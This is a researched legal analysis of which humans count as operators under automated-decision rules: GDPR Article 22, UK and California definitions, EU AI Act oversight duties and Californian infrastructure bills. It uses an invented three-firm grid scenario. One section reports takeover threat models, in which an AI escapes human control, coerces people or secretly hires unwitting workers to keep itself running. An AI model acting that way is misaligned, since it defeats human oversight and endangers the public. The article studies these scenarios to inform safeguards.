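# Who counts as a human operator in law: rubber-stamp approval, remote operators and AI-directed workers

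## Why does it matter how the law defines a human operator?

Many laws require human involvement in automated systems. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes alone, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Older rules require a driver in the cab of a train and a licensed operator at the controls of a nuclear reactor. Newer ones determine whether someone in an office must monitor a driverless taxi. The qualifying operator is the person whose involvement satisfies such a rule, and the rules differ widely on who that can be.

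Differences between legal definitions of a human operator matter because a company that would rather run without people has a reason to look for the cheapest person who qualifies. The wording of American bills leaves plenty of room for this. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, found that some recent bills forbid "solely relying" on AI, some require a human to be the "final" decisionmaker, and others call for "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". A 2025 Virginia law on criminal justice decisions requires only some kind of human "involvement". Under certain bills, any human review exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI, and Khan warns that even a cursory look can then become an escape clause.

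The question matters most in critical infrastructure, roughly the things a society cannot do without for more than a few days. *SB 833* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill of that number, gives a legal definition of critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them, or having them do something nobody intended, would badly damage public health, safety or the economy. The bill lists sixteen sectors, including energy, dams, water, transport and financial services. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill to put a human in charge of the AI systems that state agencies use to run this infrastructure. However, the bill uses "operator" to mean the agency and calls the humans "oversight personnel".

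### The case for keeping people in critical physical jobs

Some writers on AI risk want such laws for a reason that has little to do with privacy or ordinary workplace safety. An AI that has escaped human control still needs electricity. The LessWrong essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society) argues that an AI that killed everybody tomorrow would soon lose power, because people run the power plants and make and fit replacement parts. In less extreme cases, people could stop an AI that depends on them for power, water and transport by refusing to work. For now, AI does depend on people. Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the American power and grid industry needs half a million more workers, in jobs that often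 take three or four years to learn.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar but broader argument. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both need human labour and thought to function. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its police with humans "capable of questioning or refusing orders". If machines fill those posts, the second reason disappears and the first weakens too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to bring this about even if no AI plans it, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight will lose business to a firm that does not.

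Law becomes relevant at that last step. If no firm can keep its staff while its rivals cut theirs, the natural remedy is a rule that binds all of them at once, at least within one country. Kulveit and colleagues see the same pressure between countries, which a national law does not address. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment*, among other works, and points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress.

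The most serious doubt is that an AI can need people and still control them, as employers do with wages and some regimes have done with threats. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR who shares the worry, wrote in January 2026 that within ten years AI systems will more likely than not be able to maintain and copy themselves even if every human is dead. But she also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and hold it, while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Kulveit and colleagues concede that states which depended entirely on human staff have committed genocide.

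In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agree that a society could one day run on an AI's decisions, with humans wearing cameras and receiving exact instructions through earpieces. Lee hopes people would not put up with it. He is also far more sceptical than Cotra about the timing, and gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within twenty years. They disagree about how many people the AI would need. Cotra asks whether a few thousand might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, but says that if the number ever falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers starts to matter a great deal.

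Readers discussing an essay by Lee at Understanding AI thought people helping an AI might not know what they were helping. One pointed to warehouse staff, who already pick and pack goods at a machine's direction and could not tell if the machine's purposes had changed. Another imagined an AI that earns money from remote work and hires people in cities where it has no other presence.

This limits the case for keeping people in these jobs but does not defeat it. Refusal works as a safeguard only if workers can tell that there is something to refuse, refusing does not ruin them, and enough of them refuse. Even ten million workers would be a poor safeguard if each saw only one valve and heard only one instruction.

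In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it strange that legislators insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, in fields like health care and transport, when there is significant evidence that automation works well in those fields. If Lobel is right, requiring a human sometimes makes things less safe, and requiring one who checks nothing costs money without adding protection.

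AI's physical dependence on people may not last. RAND, the American policy research organisation, warns that there could one day be millions of robots that a software update would put under the control of hostile AI. Once machines can do the work, people will stay in these jobs only where the law requires it, and the effect of that law will depend almost entirely on whom it counts as a human operator.

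### Overseeing, deciding and operating

The usual phrase "human in the loop" covers at least three different jobs. Overseeing a system means watching it run and being able to step in. Deciding means making a choice without which nothing happens. Operating, in the physical sense, means working a control such as a valve or a brake. The driver of an ordinary car does all three, but different people can do them. When a plant worker opens a valve on a manager's instruction, the worker operates the valve but the manager made the decision.

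These roles can be quickly told apart by what happens if the person falls asleep. The system carries on without an overseer, but it waits for a decider or for someone whose physical work it needs. This difference matters a lot to anyone who hopes that human refusal could halt an AI, because an overseer has to do something to refuse, while the others only have to stop.

A law can easily move a person from one of these jobs to another. SB 833 would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve each of its plans before it acted, so the person would both oversee and decide. But if an agency's own oversight personnel found prior approval "substantially disruptive", the agency would switch to reviewing the system's actions periodically, and the person would oversee without deciding. Khan sees businesses pushing in the same direction, towards workers who merely monitor a flow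 of automated processes and are "on" the loop rather than "in" it.

Overseers and deciders also share a weakness, automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Gizmodo's *Democrats want a military AI restriction law following Anthropic's Pentagon fallout* describes it as the belief that the AI can judge more accurately than you can. The belief is often true, which makes it hard to give up. Because of this bias, a person with full power to reject the machine's output may never do so.

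### Five things a definition can fix

A legal definition can specify who qualifies as an operator, where that person is, what authority they have, how much time and information they get, and who comes up with the decision. A law may define one of these in detail and leave the others undefined.

McNerney's second attempt, a 2026 bill on electricity and gas utilities, got further than most. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, in *SB 1011* (2026), explains that the bill as introduced would have required a human to review and approve whatever a high-risk automated system produced. If the output amounted to an engineering decision, that human had to be a licensed engineer. This version was fairly strict about who the reviewer had to be, but it did less to ensure that the engineer would have time to read the output.

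A later version addressed that. An analysis of it from the California Legislature lists four criteria for the staff who approve the model's recommendations. They must have relevant expertise. They must get enough information, time and data to evaluate each recommendation. They must be free to reject, modify or defer it without being penalized. Workflows, performance targets and operational pressure must not make rejection impractical. A firm that wanted only a signature would have real difficulty meeting these criteria.

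Amendments of 18 May 2026 appear to have struck all four, judging by the relettered paragraphs in the text at GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026). They also appear to have left the state's utilities commission to write its own requirements. Ten days later the bill went to the inactive file at McNerney's request. SB 833 also stalled when a committee held it in August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*.

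Even in their strongest form, the four criteria did not restrict where the reviewer works. A location rule would require the operator to be at the site, or at least in the country. A reader of Understanding AI proposed such a rule for repair robots. It would ban control over the internet and require on-site operators, each controlling up to ten robots. Another reader objected that cheating would be hard to catch because nobody can easily see whether a robot has a wireless connection.

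The criteria also assumed that the model proposes and the person reviews, but a law can require the person to do some or all of the thinking. Khan cites an Illinois nursing bill that names tasks AI may not perform, including nursing assessments, care plans and triage decisions, which leaves those tasks to nurses. Khan also cites a California employment bill under which a manager would have to gather independent evidence before acting on an algorithm's recommendation, and so repeat at least some of the analysis.

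### An invented law about the grid

Suppose a country passes a law that includes the sentence "Every switching order on the regional grid shall be given by a human operator." A switching order is an instruction to open or close a switch that connects or disconnects part of the network, for instance to isolate a fault or make a line safe for a repair crew. Suppose also that the law exempts automatic reclosers, devices that cut the power when they sense a fault and restore it if the fault clears. (The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications complained that SB 1011 as first written might have stopped utilities from using them.) The law contains nothing else about the operator.

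Three firms run parts of this grid. Each has an AI system that works out which switches to open and when, and each keeps a log with an employee's name beside every order.

One of them relies on rubber-stamp approval, which is formal sign-off by a person who does not examine what they sign. The employee is a trained grid controller who works in a control room in the region and has full authority to refuse. About 600 orders from the AI appear on the screen in an eight-hour shift, or one every 48 seconds, and the controller presses a button marked "Issue" for each one. The override rate, meaning the share of orders the controller changes or rejects, was zero last year.

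Another firm has closed its control room and given the work to remote operators, who control the equipment from an office on another continent. They are experienced, take their time studying each order the AI proposes, and reject some. None of them has visited the region, they live under a different country's laws, and their orders reach the grid over a long-distance data link.

The remaining firm has plenty of staff, all of them at the substations. They are AI-directed workers, meaning that they do the physical work and the AI decides what that work is. Each wears a camera and an earpiece. The AI tells a worker which cabinet to open, has the worker read the order aloud on a recorded line, and then tells them which handle to turn. Any worker could refuse, and the switch would stay where it was. But their six weeks of training don't cover how power flows through a network, and nobody tells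 them what an order is for.

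## When does a human's involvement stop a decision being "solely automated" under the GDPR?

European courts and regulators have dealt with rubber-stamp approval for years under Article 22 of the GDPR, though in cases about loans, job applications and taxi drivers rather than switching orders. Article 22 restricts what a firm may do without a human reviewer, but it does not require the firm to employ one. The restriction no longer applies once the firm has a reviewer who counts as a qualifying operator, so much of the argument is about the word "solely".

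### What Article 22 forbids

*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), lists three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The case is known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. First, there must be a decision. Second, it must be "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. Third, it must have legal effects on that person or affect them "similarly significantly".

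An automated decision has a legal effect if it changes somebody's rights or status, for example by cancelling a contract, refusing a benefit or turning a traveller away at the border. Refusing someone credit, a job or a university place can have a similarly significant effect, but showing them an advertisement for clothes usually doesn't.

The CJEU read the article as prohibiting such decisions in principle, whether or not the person objects, even though the text refers to a "right" not to be subject to them. They are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In each case the person must be able to get a human to intervene, put their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

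Under the contract exception, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may be able to argue that software has to do the first sift, because nobody could read them all. So a volume of work that would reduce a reviewer to rubber-stamping can also be a lawful reason for having no reviewer.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the contract exception as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The change would let a firm rely on the exception even where a human could have made the decision. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law. It would give firms less reason to pretend that a human decides, but it keeps the word "solely" and doesn't settle when a human's involvement is only a pretence.

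### The regulators' test

The GDPR does not define "solely". The EU's national data protection authorities interpreted the term in guidelines known as WP251, which they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines do not bind courts, but judges and regulators have borrowed heavily from their wording.

WP251 says a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the computer's profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result. It is not solely automated if a person reviews the computer's recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding.

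A reviewer's authority and competence are easier to check than their influence, since a job description and a training certificate provide much of the evidence. A reviewer who has never changed a result may be approving results without examining them, or may have examined every case and found the machine right each time. WP251 has no rule for distinguishing the two, but it does tell firms to record how far humans are involved and at what stage, so an inspector has at least some record to read.

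### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case dealt with a different claim of human involvement, that the human works somewhere else. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

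A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score could itself be the decision. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU held that calculating the score could be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU was also concerned that consumers would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not know how the score was calculated.

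This makes it much harder to defend a process by pointing to the person at the end of it. If a score determines the outcome of loan applications nearly every time, calculating the score is itself the decision, even if a loan officer has full power to ignore the score and signs off afterwards.

The ruling's scope is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, pointed out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. The judges set no threshold for "strongly", and another court could find that another lender gives the score less weight. They also stressed that three parties were involved: the agency, the lender and the applicant. A firm that both runs the software and employs the reviewer cannot claim ignorance of its own method, and the dispute is again about what the reviewer does.

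### What did Uber's reviewers do?

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this question in three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola Cabs. In one of them, Uber had permanently deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud.

Uber's defence appeared strong on paper. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software used dozens of rules to flag possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

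The court rejected Uber's argument for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases where the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that Uber also did not make clear what qualifications the reviewers had.

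The fourth driver lost on this point because the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this.

Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, notes that the appeal judges overturned the lower court's finding on whether the human reviewers counted. Under the appeal ruling, the firm must show what its reviewers did, and a protocol that tells them what to do is not enough. An interview is better evidence, though a determined firm could fake that too, by holding a five-minute call with the outcome already on the screen.

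The ruling did not depend on the reviewers being in Kraków. Article 22 sets no rule about where reviewers work, and their involvement would presumably have failed the same test in Amsterdam.

Ola's drivers asked for information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way the company allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's summary of the case. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on all three rulings, reports that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms worked. This information also matters for the question of human involvement, because drivers who cannot find out how a decision was made have little chance of proving that no human made it.

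### The British definition

Britain kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU. It has since replaced Article 22 in its version with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

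Unlike the EU text, the UK GDPR includes the regulators' word "meaningful", but it doesn't define it. Article 22A names one factor to consider, which is how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22D allows a government minister, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations declaring whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case. A minister could use this power to rule out quick approvals or to accept them as meaningful.

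In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM is automated decision-making), which gives five criteria for human involvement. The human should assess the decision while doing so can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The human should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

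The ICO wants a human to review every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. The review must also happen before the firm applies the decision. Designing the system does not count as human involvement, nor does entering the data if the system then makes the decision.

The ICO's page still called this guidance a draft in July 2026. The consultation had closed on 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version that summer. Slaughter and May, another law firm, warned that the draft's positions could change.

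### What the ICO found when it looked at employers

The ICO also spoke to more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools, all of them volunteers, between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Most thought the rules on solely automated decisions did not apply to them. They told the ICO that software scored the candidates but hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went forward.

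The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice these employers were using hiring tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers facing a large pile of applications looked at the high scorers and often ignored the rest. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but reads the greens and some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a manager issued them.

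Thirty-odd volunteers are not a representative sample. I would be wrong to stretch them into a figure for the whole economy.

 Still, firms that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average, and even they had mostly got it wrong.

The case study also shows that the same manager can qualify as an operator for one candidate and rubber-stamp the decision on the next that same afternoon. A definition based only on the reviewer's identity or job title will not distinguish between the two decisions.

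### The Californian definition

California's privacy agency took a different approach in regulations that the state approved in September 2025 and that give businesses until January 2027 to comply. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in important matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". Under the regulations, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

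This definition uses "analyze" rather than "meaningful". That makes it a little easier to test, because "analyze" describes something a person either did or didn't do.

| | WP251 | ICO draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change it |
| Skill | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
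| Material | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| Spot checks | Not mentioned | Not enough | Not mentioned |
| Minimum time per case | None | None | None |
| Location of the reviewer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The ICO's British draft sets the highest standard of skill for reviewers. A reviewer who knows that a score of 40 means "reject" can arguably interpret and use the output, but may not know when the score is likely to be wrong. But California's definition is in a binding regulation, while the ICO's criteria are guidance on a single undefined word.

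An earlier draft from California's agency also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to the CJEU's idea of a lender that draws strongly on a score. The agency dropped that part in 2025, so a business can still fall outside the rules if its reviewer analyses the file and then follows the score almost every time.

None of these definitions sets a minimum review time, and none protects a reviewer who repeatedly refuses approval, which the utility bill SB 1011 once would have done.

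If the invented grid firms' switching orders were decisions about people, the controller who issues one every 48 seconds would have great trouble showing any influence on the results, despite having the authority and the training. The remote operators on another continent would count as human involvement, since they study each order and reject some. The AI-directed workers at the substations would not, because they lack the knowledge to assess an order and have no role in choosing it. This body of law therefore deals fairly well with rubber-stamping and AI-directed work, two of the three ways of complying on paper, but does nothing about operators' distance.

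### Why a nominal reviewer pays

A firm that automates important decisions in the EU must fit one of the GDPR's exceptions, tell people about the logic involved and let them contest the result. Those particular duties don't apply if a human is meaningfully involved. Firms gain less from involving a human in Britain, because the new law permits most solely automated decisions as long as the firm provides safeguards. The ICO tells employers that they can choose between meaningful involvement and the safeguards.

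Firms also have a tempting third option, which is to claim human involvement without properly reviewing the decisions. If a firm rejects 10,000 applicants a year, reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours, close to a full-time job, while ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. Either way, a human's name is on every rejection, and the two processes look the same from the outside.

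Official statistics don't distinguish real human review from nominal review. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that real use is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Its own findings on recruitment make that inference hard to accept, since those employers had also said "decision support". The assessment also cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, but this figure only measures how many believe or say they have a reviewer.

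Making decisions with no human involvement is risky. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, says that Uber's computer system suspended drivers over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them over low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal. In a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it also denies ever automating permanent deactivations.

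CNIL's list does not include permanent deactivation for fraud, the kind of decision that the team in Kraków handled. There may be several reasons for the omission, but a company lawyer comparing the two cases would notice that even weak human review gives the firm an argument, which persuaded one court before failing on appeal. Khan's warning that a cursory look can become an escape clause applies in Europe too. European law can address this problem, but someone has to obtain the evidence first.

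### Where the article stops

Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them. Suppose the grid controller at the invented firm approves two of the AI's orders within the same minute. One disconnects a particular household because software has predicted from the household's payment record that it will not pay. The other opens a circuit breaker and blacks out 10,000 homes.

The household has a case because the software evaluated personal data, the result was serious, and the controller only pressed "Issue". The 10,000 homes have no case under this article, even though the harm is far greater, because the AI worked from voltages and loads and made no judgement about any person. An order to open a valve at a waterworks or change the output of a power station falls outside the article for the same reason.

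The ICO reads "solely automated" decisions more narrowly still. In its view, a system that merely applies a simple rule that a human set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, makes no decision of its own. An automatic recloser that cuts the power at a preset current would fall outside the category on that ground too.

Drafters of a law for the grid could borrow the tests of authority, competence and actual influence, but would have to apply them to the physical action instead of a person's data. Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to such a law because it covers AI used as a safety component in running electricity, gas and water supplies.

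## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require of the human overseer?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act places no personal duty on the human overseer. The Act is largely a product safety law, and Article 14 requires the provider, the body that develops and supplies an AI system, to design every high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the body that uses the system, to assign suitable people to oversee it, but it places no personal duty on them either.

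The Act refers to human overseers as "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", not as operators. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, "operator" covers providers, deployers, manufacturers, importers, distributors and their representatives.

### What the provider has to build

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can meet this design duty even if nobody uses the oversight features.

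Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Its aims do not include keeping AI dependent on human cooperation. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a company selling software to a utility might build in a stop button and specify that the utility keep someone near it.

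Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that they are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
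- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to override an output, so they must have the means to override it but need not consider whether to. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" also lets the provider argue that a particular system needs less oversight.

These powers let a person oversee the system, but nothing in the first four paragraphs of Article 14 requires the system to wait for a human decision. An AI could run a power grid all night while its overseer slept, and its design could still comply, though the deployer might be breaching its own obligations.

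Pressing the stop button usually makes a factory robot safe, but when a grid's control software stops, somebody has to run the grid without it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires the deployer to keep enough people who know how, so a utility that had dismissed its controllers could have a working stop button that everyone was afraid to use.

### What the deployer has to do

Paragraph 2 of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority and competence also appear in the European regulators' test under Article 22 of the GDPR. Support is less familiar. It could plausibly include enough time, information and colleagues, but Article 26 doesn't specify what it covers.

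The next paragraph preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the provider's oversight measures. So the deployer decides how many people to employ, how long their shifts are and how many systems each person watches.

The provider can limit that freedom. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the instructions for a grid system allow one controller to review at most 40 orders an hour, a utility that sends its controller 75, as the first of the invented grid firms does, would break the Act. But the provider also has to sell the system, and a rival that sets no such limit can offer one that needs fewer staff.

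Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must report serious incidents, which include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout fixed by morning may not count as irreversible, but it would still be a serious incident if it led to a death or serious harm to property.

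### Which infrastructure systems does it cover?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes at point 2 AI systems intended as "safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the meaning of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. A system used solely for matters unrelated to safety, such as efficiency or convenience, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

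In May 2026, before those changes took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a narrow test for point 2. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the state must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same software used by an undesignated company falls outside point 2. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples that show where the draft sets the boundary.

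| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown; guarding a site's perimeter | Forecasting demand; forecasting grid imbalances under human supervision; warning controllers of likely outages |
| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
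| Gas | No example given | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance, if separate safety systems remain |
| Heating | No example given | Patrol robots that can detect problems but not act on them |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; spotting heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic flow without triggering any change |

The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. An AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for a human to check, to "enrich the decision-making process", is not. The outage-warning system is not high-risk, partly because it leaves any action to the controller. But the controller may depend heavily on that warning, and a missed warning could be as bad as a wrong order.

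The presence of a human controller helps take the AI out of the high-risk class, and Articles 14 and 26 then no longer require that controller to have competence, training, authority or support. The human who justifies the exemption can therefore be the kind of nominal reviewer that the Act would otherwise rule out.

The imbalance forecast is the most doubtful example. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and then the electricity supply, but leaves the system out because the link to harm is indirect. That exclusion may not hold under the new paragraph on systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so they won't settle the question.

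The AI at the three invented grid firms would probably be high-risk under the Act if the firms were in the EU and designated as critical entities. It works out the orders that make a line safe for a repair crew, so a wrong order could kill someone.

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to AI that is a safety component of a product, such as a train or road vehicle, covered by EU rail or vehicle approval law. The Commission must take the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, "into account" when it writes certain rules under those laws. It does not have to do the same for Article 26, which contains the duty to assign competent people.

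### Dates, fines and unfinished guidance

The duties for infrastructure systems have not started. The Digital Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The amendments, as reproduced from the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26.

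According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act will apply to systems already in use when the duties start only if their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. The deadline for systems used by public authorities is 2 August 2030. A private utility therefore has a reason to install its AI by November 2027 and to describe every later update as minor.

The maximum fine for breaching the provider's or deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. A utility with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

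Until a court or regulator applies the articles, companies will look to guidelines and standards for what "effectively" and "necessary" mean. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May. The Act also requires guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines would follow to help companies comply.

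The technical standard is also late. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to finish the AI Act standards by the fourth quarter of 2026. Standards matter because if a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

The German standards body DIN published the human oversight part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) as a draft in August 2026. Its contents list is more concrete than Article 14, with sections on reaction times, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Retrospective review may help improve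 a grid system, but it comes too late to prevent the blackout being reviewed.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary of the same draft, says the draft is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems and is not specific to any sector. A utility may therefore not find guidance in it on how many substations one person can safely watch.

### The two-person rule

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 is much stricter than the rest. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The system's logs must identify those people.

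EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is deemed disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users. Where the rule applies, no one may act on the system's output until people have verified it. Those people are therefore deciders as well as overseers, and "verified", like "analyze" in California's privacy regulations, refers to something they must actually do.

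If a drafter copied this rule for the grid, no switching order would take effect until two qualified people had separately verified it. Either of them could then block an order by doing nothing. This would make human refusal a much stronger check on AI than a stop button does, because an AI would need to persuade, deceive or coerce both people for each order.

The staff time needed would depend on how carefully the two people checked each order. If each spent two minutes on every one of the first hypothetical firm's 600 orders, the work would take 40 hours per shift and require five controllers. The firm might respond by sending fewer orders, or by hiring a second person to approve them without checking.

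A second reviewer also helps much less if both people make the same mistakes. If each misses one bad order in five and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If they miss orders because they trust the same reassuring display, both will miss close to one in five. The word "separately" is meant to prevent this, and the DIN draft has a section on keeping biometric reviewers independent, but separating the reviewers doesn't help much if they both see the same display.

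The best argument against applying the full two-person rule to power grids is that it causes delay. If two people hesitate over a face match, usually nobody stops the person in the crowd, but if they hesitate over a grid fault, equipment may burn or the fault may spread. A workable version would have to exempt automatic protection devices and real emergencies, and might cover only the most consequential orders, such as those that cut off a whole town. The emergency exemption would give firms a reason to call more of their orders emergencies.

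### Can anyone prove automation bias?

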